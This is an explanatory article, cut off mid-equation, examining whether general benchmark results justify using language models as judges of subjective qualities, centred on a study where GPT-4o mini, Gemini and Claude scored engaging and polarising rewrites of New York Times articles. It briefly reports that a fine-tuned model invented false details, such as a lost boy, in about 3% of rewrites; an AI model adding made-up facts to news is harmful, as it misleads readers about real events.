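# Do general capability benchmarks show that a language model can judge subjective qualities?

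## What are AI judges, general benchmarks and subjective qualities?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write and follow instructions. The best-known families are GPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers and companies also use these models to evaluate text. They give a model an essay, a chatbot's reply or a news article and ask for a score, which they use in place of a human reader's opinion. A model used this way is called a judge, and the practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge".

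AI judges score some things that have a right answer, such as the solution to an equation, and others that don't, such as how engaging or polarising an article is. Researchers who want scores for subjective qualities like these often justify their choice of model by citing its results on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, translation or image understanding.

### How a judge works

A judge needs a text, a criterion and a scale. Take a paragraph from an imaginary local newspaper:

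> The council voted six to five on Tuesday to close Harbour Street to cars. Supporters called it a victory for children's lungs. Opponents called it the latest attack on people who have to drive to work.

To find out how polarising a paragraph is, someone can give a language model a prompt (an instruction) to rate the text from 1 (not at all polarising) to 10 (extremely polarising) and reply with a number, followed by the paragraph itself. The model then gives a rating, say 6, without any human reader judging the text. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, perhaps 45% for "6" and 30% for "7", and the software picks one, so the same prompt can produce a 6 one time and a 7 the next. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) used similar prompts on 13,508 articles from *The New York Times*.

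In their survey of the field, *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the general case as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the texts and R is the result. When n is 1, the judge scores a single text, as above. This arrangement needs the fewest requests, 13,508 for 13,508 articles, but little keeps the scale consistent. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warned that single scores can miss small differences between two texts and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

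When n is 2, the judge compares two texts. Suppose a second version of the story ends after "cars" and adds only that the debate had covered air quality and commuting times. The judge now sees both versions in one prompt and has to say which is more polarising. It can measure each text against the other, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that comparisons match human opinion better than single scores do. However, comparisons are also more influenced by superficial traits such as length and tone. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, because 13,508 articles make about 91 million pairs. A sorting procedure could need far fewer comparisons, but only if the judge were consistent, and judges sometimes rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

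A rubric breaks the criterion into smaller checks. For polarisation, it might give three points if the text attributes bad motives to one side, two if it uses loaded labels and one if it leaves out a side's reasons. The judge answers each item and a program adds up the points. Whoever wrote the rubric, rather than the model, therefore decides much of what "polarising" means, such as whether the word "attack" counts when the reporter is only quoting it. Rubrics can be long. In Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), a test of office work with complicated visual files, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna checks each piece of work against about 70 weighted criteria on average.

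For mathematics, Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 solve each problem first, then showed it that solution as a reference while it graded other models' answers. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials without the reference and in 3 of 20 with it. This works because the judge can find the solution to a math problem independently. The method can't be applied to the Harbour Street paragraph, which has no solution to use as a reference.

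### Where the practice came from

Older programs for grading text, such as BLEU and ROUGE, counted the words that an answer shared with a reference answer. They worked badly on open-ended questions, where two good answers may share almost no phrases. Human raters could grade such answers, but they were slow and expensive. Several groups tried replacing them with language models at about the same time, and Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic case for this approach.

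"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" collected answers from six chatbots to 80 two-part questions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and picked the better one. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. On a sample of 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, GPT-4 matched 87% of the votes that were not ties. GPT-4 was attractive as a judge because it agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, and it didn't get tired.

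The "over 80% agreement" result is now historical, and it is narrower than it sounds. The study covered one broad question, which reply a person would prefer, and combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into that single preference. Agreement also ranged from about 70% when the two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better, so a collection with many lopsided pairs will make any judge look better.

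Zheng and colleagues started from the complaint that general benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, could not distinguish the chatbots people liked from the raw models they were built on. The raw model LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 on MMLU, while a smaller model trained on a few thousand good conversations scored 37.3. GPT-4 reversed the order when it rated their conversation, giving LLaMA-13B 2.61 out of 10 and the smaller model 5.95. These figures measure how well a model talks rather than how well it judges, but they show that test scores and human preferences can rank models in opposite orders.

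The practice has since spread well beyond chat. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, examined how commonly cited papers justify it and found four recurring assumptions: that models can stand in for human raters, that they are capable evaluators, that they can handle large volumes, and that they are cheap. Volume and price are easy to check, but capability is harder, so general benchmarks are used as evidence for it.

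### What general benchmarks test

A general benchmark is a test of broad ability that uses the same questions for every model, so people can compare models. Four of these benchmarks cover the abilities researchers cite most often.

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) contains 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects, including physics, law and psychology. Most offer ten answers. The model works through each question in writing and finishes with a letter. A short script then looks for a phrase such as "answer is (C)" and compares the letter with the answer key. If the script finds no letter, it picks one at random.

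MATH tests problem-solving with 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*). In one problem, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must find how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is 7, made up of six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows. A program grades only the final answer, not the reasoning, by comparing it with the key, and it treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number.

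*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,550 college-level questions with images such as charts, chemical structures and sheet music. About 94% are multiple choice, and the benchmark again scores answers against a key. Final-year students who could consult their textbooks scored between 76% and 89% on the questions from their own subjects.

Translation is different, because a sentence has many good translations. WMT23, the 2023 round of an annual competition for translation systems, covered 14 translation directions and texts ranging from news to product reviews and game manuals. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)*, had professional annotators rate the systems' translations against the original text. Developers who want a single number quickly tend to use an automatic metric instead. Some metrics count the characters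 or words that a translation shares with a human reference, and others are small models trained to predict human ratings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Models* lists a WMT23 score of 74.1 for Gemini 1.5 Flash in a table with percentages for other tests, but this score is not the percentage of sentences translated correctly.

The human reference is a less reliable standard than an answer key. For Chinese to English, Kocmi and colleagues found the 2023 reference worse than most of the machine translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, also examined expert error annotations from later rounds and found that the human reference did not come first in any of the three 2024 language pairs. They then deliberately corrupted references. When they swapped a name, so that a painting by Vicente Siso became one by Pablo Picasso, a metric based on shared characters scored the translation higher against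 the corrupted reference in 98% of cases. The best trained metric did so in 23%. Translation is thus the only one of the four tests whose scoring already involves judgement. The original text still limits what can count as correct, so replacing Siso with Picasso is an error regardless of who reads the translation.

Leading models now score close to the maximum on the older tests. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 first with 92.38% on 1 September 2026, up from 72.6% for the best model at the test's launch in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the best score on MATH's hardest problems at 98%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MMLU-Pro and a 500-problem version of MATH as "legacy". Several tests in its current index use a language model to grade answers with a rubric, so a high score on a newer general benchmark may itself depend on an AI judge.

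### Subjective qualities and what it takes to measure them

A subjective quality is a property of a text that depends on readers' reactions or judgements and has no answer key. Whether the Harbour Street paragraph is polarising, unlike its word count, depends on how people react to it, and a cyclist and a van driver may disagree without either being mistaken. Such qualities can still be measured. A curry may be too hot for some people and not for others, but a restaurant can find out what share of its customers send it back.

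*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which the words for these qualities can be imprecise. A word may have several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to bodies, feelings or reputations, or it may have one meaning with no sharp boundary, like "tall". "Polarising" is imprecise in both ways. It can mean that a text favours one camp, has a hostile tone, or drives readers further apart, and each of these comes in degrees. A judge given only the word still returns a number, but the number doesn't show which meaning the judge applied.

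Social scientists have long had this problem with things like intelligence and democracy, and their vocabulary fits AI judges well. A construct is the quality that a score is supposed to measure. Physical fitness is a construct, and a time over two kilometres is one score for it. Chehbouni and colleagues describe four steps from construct to score: everything people mean by a word, the precise definition a researcher adopts, the procedure for scoring, and the scores. For the Harbour Street paragraph, the procedure is the prompt with its ten-point scale and the score is 6, but the prompt doesn't include the second step, a definition.

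Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. A bathroom scale that reads 70 kilos, then 74, then 67 within a minute is unreliable. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. A scale that always reads two kilos too high is perfectly reliable but wrong. Averaging many readings reduces random errors like the first scale's, but it doesn't remove a constant error like the second's. An accurate scale can also fail on validity if its owner uses it to measure fitness. Likewise, an AI judge may give the same score of 6 every time and still be responding to angry vocabulary when its user wanted to measure the effect on readers.

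Correlation is the most common statistic in this field. It describes how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no such pattern) to 1. Ice-cream sales and temperature have a positive correlation. The standard version, Pearson's r, is

r = cov(x, y) / (sₓ · sᵧ)

where cov(x, y), the covariance, measures how far the two sets depart from their averages in step, and sₓ and sᵧ are their standard deviations, which measure how spread out each set is. Suppose readers give three articles 2, 4 and 6 for polarisation and a judge gives them 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the judge never once gave the readers' score. The heavy bathroom scale has a correlation of 1 with an accurate one for the same reason. Correlation rewards a judge for getting the order and the relative spacing right and overlooks a constant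 error, which is harmless to someone who wants to rank articles and serious for someone who wants to keep them all below 5. The share of exact matches would expose the error, but it also counts matches that come about by luck, for which statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct.

Chehbouni and colleagues point out that early studies of judges relied mainly on correlation with human ratings. To measure this correlation for a new quality, a researcher has to recruit readers, write instructions for them and pay them. Benchmark results are free and already published, so researchers may be tempted to skip this work and trust a model's scores for a subjective quality because the model does well on general benchmarks. This is the benchmark inference, which Cheng and colleagues used to defend their choice of judge for the news articles.

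## What happened when a model was chosen by its benchmark results to score news articles?

Editors want people to finish articles, and they also want the articles to keep the newspaper's chosen political tone. Cheng and colleagues, marketing researchers at Harvard Business School and the University of Washington, tried to train a language model to rewrite articles so that they were more engaging but not much more polarising. To test whether this worked, they needed scores for thousands of texts, and they got most of these scores from language models. They released the study in May 2025 as a Marketing Science Institute working paper. The journal *Marketing Science* has asked for a revision, so they may still correct some of the errors discussed here.

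### How GPT-4o mini scored the articles

The 13,508 articles appeared in *The New York Times* between January 2019 and May 2021. Yoganarasimhan and Iakovetskaia (2024), in *From Feeds to Inboxes*, had used the newspaper's Most Emailed and Most Shared lists to study what people pass on. Every article in the set was therefore already popular with readers, so dull ones are probably scarce.

Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, to rate each article from 1 to 10 for engagement and, in a separate prompt, for polarisation. They set the model's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its word choice, and scored each article once. Engagement averaged 7.68 with a standard deviation of 0.82, so most articles got a 7, an 8 or a 9. Polarisation averaged 5.53 and varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.37.

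The prompts didn't define either quality. In the paper, an engaging article is one that attracts readers' attention and keeps them interested, and a polarising article is one that is politically divisive. But the paper also uses "polarization", "slant" and "editorial stance" interchangeably, and notes that for a newspaper whose articles run from neutral to left-leaning, a polarisation score is in effect a score for leftward slant. The human raters worked from another definition, under which a polarising article contains extreme views from either Democrats or Republicans. An article can easily fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. A calm article that gives only the Democratic case for a housing bill is slanted without being extreme, and a report on two factions of Democrats shouting at each other about the same bill may be divisive without leaning right or left.

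The researchers tested whether the wording of the prompt affected GPT's ratings. The ratings stayed consistent when they added the raters' definitions, and largely consistent when they asked about left-leaning bias instead. However, in a left-leaning newspaper these definitions will tend to pick out the same articles, so the test can't show which definition the model applied. A set that included some furious right-wing columns would distinguish between the definitions.

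The paper gives several reasons for trusting the scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but only the last two concern a model's ability to judge an article. The model was known for strong performance on many language tasks, and models of this kind can handle tasks they were never trained for. The older GPT-3 could write news articles that people often couldn't tell from a journalist's. GPT-3.5 Turbo's polarisation ratings for the same set of articles had matched human ratings well on average. The authors also collected new human ratings for about 1,000 articles.

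Articles that GPT scored as more engaging also tended to get higher polarisation scores. Each additional point of engagement went with 1.09 more points of polarisation, or 1.07 after controlling for topic. Differences between topics, such as political stories being both more engaging and more polarising than recipes, therefore don't fully explain the pattern.

GPT-4o mini then rewrote every article twice, once to make it more engaging and once to make it less so. One original, headlined "'Covid-19 Parties' Probably Didn't Involve Intentional Spread", reported that officials had withdrawn a claim about people trying to catch the virus. GPT's livelier headline was "The Shocking Rise of 'Covid-19 Parties': A Dangerous Gamble for Immunity?" GPT also scored the rewrites. The livelier versions averaged 8.99 for engagement and 5.89 for polarisation, and the duller versions averaged 3.10 and 3.09.

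The model was grading its own writing, and the prompt had changed. It had scored each original alone, but it scored the two rewrites together in a prompt that asked which was more engaging. The rise from 7.68 to 8.99 therefore mixes the effect of the new text with the effect of the new prompt. Almost every livelier version scored exactly 9, which also weakens the finding that articles with larger gains in engagement had larger gains in polarisation. If every rewrite scores 9, the gain is 9 minus the original's score, so the analysis is largely sorting the originals by engagement again.

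### Two ways to rewrite an article

Prompting gave the authors little control over the trade-off, so they trained their own models, starting from Llama-3-8b, an openly available model from Meta. They first trained it on originals paired with GPT's livelier versions until it could produce similar rewrites. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts, with one marked as better, to make the better text more probable and the worse one less probable.

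One model learned only from pairs in which the better text was the more engaging one. It produced what can be called the engagement-only rewrite. The other model, which produced the balanced rewrite, learned from the same pairs with a correction for polarisation. In simplified notation, training tries to make this quantity small:

−log σ( [β(Δ₊ − Δ₋) − wₚ(r₊ − r₋)] / wₑ )

Here Δ₊ measures how much more probable the engaging text has become since training began, and Δ₋ measures the same for the dull text. The weights for engagement and polarisation, wₑ and wₚ, were both 0.5. A helper model supplies r₊ and r₋, which are higher for less polarising text. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. If the engaging text is also the more polarising one, r₊ − r₋ is negative, so subtracting it makes the bracket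 larger and the quantity is already fairly small. Training then pushes the model less strongly towards that text. If the engaging text is the less polarising one, training pushes harder.

GPT-4o mini had written both texts in each pair and labelled which was more engaging and which more polarising. The balanced model therefore learned to avoid what GPT-4o mini labels as polarising. The evaluation had to test whether readers would agree with those labels.

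The authors set aside a tenth of the articles for this purpose. After some rewrites failed, they had 983 stories in three versions each: the original, an engagement-only rewrite and a balanced rewrite. One story was about coronavirus tests, which were plentiful at the White House and scarce in the Senate. The engagement-only rewrite opens with a "startling revelation" and a "chilling message". The balanced rewrite's new headline includes the words "Senators Left in the Dark While the White House Shines". Gemini scored the original and the balanced rewrite 6 for polarisation and the engagement-only rewrite 7, although some readers would find the balanced rewrite's headline more partisan than the original's.

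### Why Gemini became the judge

Cheng and colleagues chose Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2024, to score the three versions because, they said, it had shown "superior performance" on MMLU-Pro, MATH, WMT23 and MMMU. They cited a Google announcement for this. They also wanted to avoid GPT, because it had produced the training data and earlier research suggested that models favour their own output.

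The worry about GPT was sensible, but it was a reason to exclude only one company's models, so the benchmark results were the only evidence in favor of Gemini. The paper reports no correlation between Gemini's scores and human ones.

The correlations with human ratings that the paper does report, 0.72 for polarisation and 0.65 for engagement, are for GPT-4o mini. They measure how well GPT ranked different original articles, from mild to inflammatory, whereas Gemini had to detect differences between versions of one story. In a footnote, the authors compare these correlations to an agreement rate of about 70% among human raters in earlier research, and conclude that GPT agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. But a correlation of 0.72 doesn't mean that two raters agree 72% of the time, because a constant difference between their scores can lower the agreement rate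 without changing the correlation.

After using Gemini, the authors repeated the evaluation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that they also introduced by citing its strong performance on major benchmarks. They then turned to people.

For one of the human checks, 230 undergraduates rated short extracts based on 70 of the stories. Fifty said their own answers were not of good quality and dropped out, which left 180. Each student read an original, a balanced rewrite and an engagement-only rewrite, each from a different story, in random order. They saw definitions and examples beforehand and had to spend at least 30 seconds on each text. One example, evidently meant to be engaging, begins "In a bold move that's sure to spark national conversation". The rewrites are full of phrases like this, so students may have learned from the examples to count the style as engaging.

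For the other check, one hired rater scored all 983 stories in all three versions with a detailed rubric. The rubric covered emotional appeal, calls to action, the opening, irrelevant material and storytelling for engagement, and framing, the range of perspectives, tone and informativeness for polarisation. Because there was only one rater, the study can't show how closely a second person using the same rubric would have agreed. GPT's correlations of 0.72 and 0.65 were also calculated against the hired rater's scores.

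### What the four evaluators found

Each number below is an average difference in points on the ten-point scale.

| Comparison | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 180 students | Hired rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engagement** | | | | |
| Balanced rewrite minus original | +2.13 | +1.82 | +0.62 | +1.31 |
| Engagement-only rewrite minus original | +2.57 | +1.49 | +0.62 | +1.39 |
| Balanced minus engagement-only | −0.44 | +0.32 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
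| **Polarisation** | | | | |
| Balanced rewrite minus original | +0.80 | +0.88 | −0.20 | +1.42 |
| Engagement-only rewrite minus original | +1.75 | +1.15 | +0.23 | +1.89 |
| Balanced minus engagement-only | −0.95 | −0.27 | −0.43 | −0.46 |

All four evaluators (two unrelated models, a group of students and a rater with a rubric) rated the balanced rewrite less polarising than the engagement-only rewrite. This comparison tests the new training method most directly. The size of the difference is less certain than its direction, since the gap between Gemini's scores is more than three times the gap between Claude's.

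Gemini rated the balanced rewrite less engaging than the engagement-only one, while Claude rated it more engaging. Each model scored 983 stories, so neither result is plausibly due to chance. The students and the hired rater saw practically no difference between the rewrites. Both models had good benchmark results, but the authors could not have used those results to determine which model to believe or to predict that people would agree with neither.

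The hired rater found the balanced rewrite much more polarising than the original, while the students rated it slightly less polarising. The rubric may partly explain this, because it counts a shortage of facts as a sign of polarisation. A rewrite that drops some figures to make room for a dramatic opening would score higher even if its politics stayed the same. The students had no such instruction. They also saw fewer stories, which could also explain the difference, and the study didn't test which explanation is right.

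The order of the versions in the prompt may also have affected the models' scores. Gemini and Claude saw all three versions together, always with the original as Version A, the balanced rewrite as B and the engagement-only rewrite as C. The authors don't mention shuffling them. If a model tends to favour a text because of its place in the prompt, that tendency affects every difference in the table's first two columns. Running the prompts again in a different order would have separated the effect of position from the effect of the text. The students saw the versions in random order and agreed with the models on the direction of the main polarisation result, which offers some reassurance about that result.

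There is more direct evidence that the other versions in a prompt affected a text's score. When the originals shared a prompt with the balanced and engagement-only rewrites, Gemini gave them an average of 5.37 for engagement. In another experiment, the authors trained a model to make articles less polarising, and it produced rather flat prose. When the originals shared a prompt with one of these flat rewrites and a new balanced version, their average was 6.81. Each average covers 998 articles from a test set of 1,181, so at least 815 articles must be in both groups, and the rest are too few to explain the increase. The *Times*'s articles seem to have scored 1.44 points higher because Gemini was comparing them with duller text.

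This helps to explain why the models' ratings showed much larger improvements in engagement than the students' ratings did. A model could compare a plain article with two livelier versions of it, while a student might read an original about tax policy and a rewrite about Hong Kong. Most newspaper readers can't compare versions either, because they never see the one the editor rejected.

### Checking the statistics

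The paper marks differences with stars. Three stars mean p < 0.001, which says that a difference this large would turn up less than once in a thousand studies if the true difference were zero. The published averages are enough to check this. The usual test divides the average difference by its standard error:

t = mean / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of people or articles. With 180 students, t has to be about 2 for p < 0.05 and about 3.35 for p < 0.001, in either direction.

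The students' difference of −0.20 has a standard deviation of 2.73, which gives a standard error of 2.73 / √180, or about 0.20, and a t of about −1. A result like this is common when there is no real difference, yet the table gives it three stars. None of the students' five starred differences reaches p < 0.001 by this test. The engagement-only rewrite's +0.23 on polarisation also has a t of about 1. The −0.43 between the two rewrites has a t of −2.2, which is reasonable evidence but far weaker than three stars indicate. The evidence is strongest for the two engagement gains of +0.62, which have t values of 3.1 and 3.3.

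Not all the errors make the results look stronger. Claude's +0.32 on engagement has a t-statistic of about 9, enough for three significance stars, but the table gives it two. Careless labelling seems more likely than an attempt to improve the results.

By the same arithmetic, the students' ratings are compatible with a true effect of the balanced rewrite on polarisation between about −0.6 and +0.2. The +0.80 from Gemini and the +1.42 from the hired rater are well outside that range. The students' ratings therefore make an increase that large unlikely, at least for the stories they read.

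The table of Gemini's raw scores has a plainer mistake, which is that it lists a maximum polarisation score of 19 for all three versions, on a scale that stops at 10. A program may have misread one of Gemini's replies. One wrong score among 998 barely changes the average, but it shows that nobody removed impossible values before computing the results.

The raw averages also don't match the main results. The balanced rewrites average 6.10 for polarisation and the originals 5.64, a difference of 0.46, compared with 0.80 in the main table. The raw table covers 998 articles and the main table 983, but the extra fifteen can't explain the gap. If the 983 are among the 998, the balanced rewrites would have to score an average of nearly 22 points lower than the originals on the other fifteen, and the largest possible drop on the scale is 9. The tables are closer on the difference between the two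 rewrites, which is −0.99 in the raw averages and −0.95 in the main table.

Among the original articles, the more engaging ones tended to be more polarising in both GPT's and the hired rater's scores, but the slope and the correlation differ on which set of scores shows the stronger link. Each extra point of engagement went with 1.09 more points of polarisation in GPT's scores and 0.73 in the hired rater's, while the correlation was about 0.38 for GPT and 0.68 for the hired rater. This happened because GPT hardly varied its engagement scores. One point was more than a standard deviation, so it went with a large change in polarisation even though the overall relationship was loose. The higher correlation isn't necessarily more accurate, because a person who scores both qualities may let a general impression of the article affect both scores.

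### Which findings survive a change of evaluator

The best-supported finding is that the balanced rewrite is less polarising than the engagement-only rewrite. This holds regardless of which model is the judge, the order of the versions, or whether the judge sees them side by side. However, the size of the difference varies with these conditions. It was 0.95 with Gemini as the judge and 0.27 with Claude, so a newspaper deciding whether the extra training is worth the effort would reach a different conclusion depending on which judge it used.

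The claim that both rewrites are more engaging than the originals also holds up, with gains of 0.62 to 2.57 points. The smallest gains came from the students, whose situation was closest to that of ordinary readers. But even they were giving an opinion on an extract they had been told to read, and nobody measured whether people would choose the rewritten article or finish it. Some of the appeal may also come from invented details. The authors checked the 983 balanced rewrites by hand and found signs of made-up or false material in about 3%. In a report on the Hong Kong protests, the model had added a ten-year-old boy who loses his parents in the crowd and finds them again with the help of strangers.

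Other conclusions depend on who does the scoring. Gemini's ratings suggest that controlling polarisation reduces engagement somewhat, but Claude's suggest an increase and the human ratings suggest no change. The paper's introduction says that the balanced model increases engagement "without significantly increasing polarization". However, the ratings from Gemini, Claude and the hired rater all showed a significant increase over the original, and the paper's results section says that the model doesn't fully prevent one. Only the students' ratings fit the introduction's wording, so it is unclear whether a newspaper that used this model would keep its editorial stance.

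The paper's further robustness checks don't resolve these disagreements, because Gemini supplied the scores in all of them. The authors replaced Llama with another model, Alpaca, and found a difference of −0.86 in polarisation between the two rewrites. They replaced GPT's training texts with human-written articles from AllSides, a site that collects left-wing, centrist and right-wing coverage of the same events, and found a difference of −0.88. They also trained nine versions of the balanced model with different weights. Raising the weight on polarisation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered polarisation by about 0.6 points and engagement by about 1.1. If Gemini's scores don't reflect what readers find engaging, all of these checks share the error, and the apparent loss of engagement would keep appearing whatever else the authors changed.

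A better check would be to calculate how often Gemini and the hired rater agree about which version of a given story is more polarising. The authors could do this because both scored the same three versions of the same 983 stories. They report only averages, which can match even when the individual judgements don't. If Gemini rates the balanced version least polarising for half the stories and the rater does so for the other half, their averages may be identical although they disagree about every story.

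Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a new version of the study would probably produce different numbers. But a researcher could still make the same argument for choosing the judge, with the current best model in place of Gemini 1.5 Flash and an updated list of benchmarks.

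## What would have to be true for benchmark results to validate a judge?

A list of benchmark results supports a choice of judge only with the help of assumptions that papers usually leave out. In 2013 the measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed a way to check arguments of this kind. As *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) summarises it, anyone who interprets a test score in a certain way should write down each inference and assumption behind the interpretation. They also need separate evidence for any decision they base on it. For Gemini 1.5 Flash and polarisation, the benchmark inference needs four premises:

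1. The benchmarks measure an ability, such as reasoning or understanding language, and not just success on their own questions.
2. The ability is general, so a model that has it for exam questions also has it for news articles.
3. Judging how polarising an article is depends on this ability.
4. The benchmarks leave out nothing else that matters for judging polarisation.

There is good evidence that the ability is fairly general, and almost none that the benchmarks cover everything a judge needs.

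### From a test score to an ability

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) points out that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were abilities. A model may have seen the questions during training, the answer key may contain mistakes, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can change the results a lot. Using many different tests reduces the effect of flaws in any one test. But *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) raises a problem that more tests of the same kind wouldn't solve.

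Many benchmarks consist of exam questions written for people. A short exam works for people because they misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible text as an example of the concept or not. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A "keystone" set S is a minimal set of questions for which

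if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

An exam can be designed so that any person who answers every question correctly must have understood the concept. But a model could interpret the concept in a way that no person would, answer every question correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls this Potemkin understanding, after the villages that were only facades. The exam is a valid test of models if they can misunderstand the concept only in the ways that people can.

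To see whether models meet this condition, the researchers asked seven of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example of it and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. The models also had to decide whether a given text was an example, which is close to what a judge does. Their reported failure rate on this task was 0.55 on a scale where guessing would score 1, so they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. Some of these texts were Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled for psychological biases. A model could explain the sunk cost fallacy and then fail to spot it in a post. Likewise, a model's good definition of "polarising" doesn't show that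 it can recognise a polarising article.

The LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* argues that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study didn't give people the same tasks. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much the models' failures differ from human ones. The models are also old by now. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets this and related evidence as showing understanding that is "real but uneven", which seems fair.

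A defender of the benchmark inference can also reply that a judge doesn't need to understand things as people do. A model that answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions correctly should do about as well on another sample from the same source, whatever happens inside it. Mancoridis and colleagues agree. But a request to rate a news article for polarisation comes from a different source, and it has no f\* because polarisation has no answer key. The defender therefore has to show that success on exams carries over to quite different tasks.

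### How general the ability is

The best evidence for the benchmark inference is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have known since 1904 that the same is true of people taking mental tests, and they call what the results share a general factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for one in a July 2026 leaderboard, using 96 model versions with results on each of twelve benchmarks. These covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long documents, following instructions and professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single component, a weighted sum of the results chosen to capture as much of their variation as possible, accounted for 79.4% of that variation. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026),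 one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

This regularity is useful for prediction. When Zhu held back each of four benchmarks of professional and tool-using work in turn, a model's average score on the other eleven predicted about 77% of the variation in its results on the one held back. A defender can reasonably ask why rating articles, also a language task, should be an exception.

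These comparisons call for caution partly because they mix old and new models. Among children of all ages, shoe size goes with vocabulary because both increase as children grow, but shoe size is a poor guide to which six-year-olds in a class know more words. Zhu found that a model's release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for the date lowered the factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to rule out no drop at all. Kearns found that the dominant factor in an older collection of results largely reflected model size. A researcher choosing a judge usually compares models from about the same time, so the general factor is probably less informative for that choice than one would expect from the headline figures.

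Models also have strengths that a single number doesn't capture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that one capability number predicts benchmark scores well, but it cites an analysis with a second dimension, "Claudiness", which means being good at programming and poor at vision and mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and the programming test HumanEval, though some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

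*AGC-Bench* (2026) is more relevant to judging because it tests creativity. Across 83 models, results in six creative domains shared a factor that accounted for 81.5% of their variation. After the researchers removed the part that reasoning ability could predict, a single factor still accounted for 76.8%. Models therefore seem to have at least one broad ability that isn't just reasoning, and judging how readers will react could depend on another such ability. Zhu notes that a benchmark for something existing tests don't cover needs an external criterion, meaning an independent measure to compare it with. For polarisation, that would be readers' reactions.

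### Whether judging depends on it

A model that can't follow a text can't judge it. If it loses track of who is speaking in the Harbour Street story, it may treat "the latest attack on people who have to drive to work" as the reporter's own opinion. Chehbouni and colleagues quote a version of this argument from translation research, where Kocmi and Federmann suggested that a model that can translate may also be able to tell good translations from bad. Competence is necessary for judging, so poor benchmark results are a good reason to reject a judge. But nearly all leading models now follow an ordinary news article easily, so this condition no longer helps anyone choose between them.

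It is tempting to go further and say that if benchmarks reflect general ability and general ability helps with judging, then models with better benchmark results must be better judges. But correlation isn't transitive. Suppose that benchmark results have a correlation of 0.8 with general ability, and general ability has a correlation of 0.6 with skill at judging. Put benchmark results (B), general ability (G) and judging skill (J) on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

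B = 0.8G + 0.6u

J = 0.6G + 0.8v

Here u is everything that affects benchmark results apart from general ability, such as practice with multiple-choice questions, and v is everything else that affects judging, such as a feel for what annoys readers. Both have a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with G. Their coefficients follow from the requirement that each variance equal 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Multiplying B by J and averaging gives

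corr(B, J) = (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) × corr(u, v) = 0.48 + 0.48 × corr(u, v)

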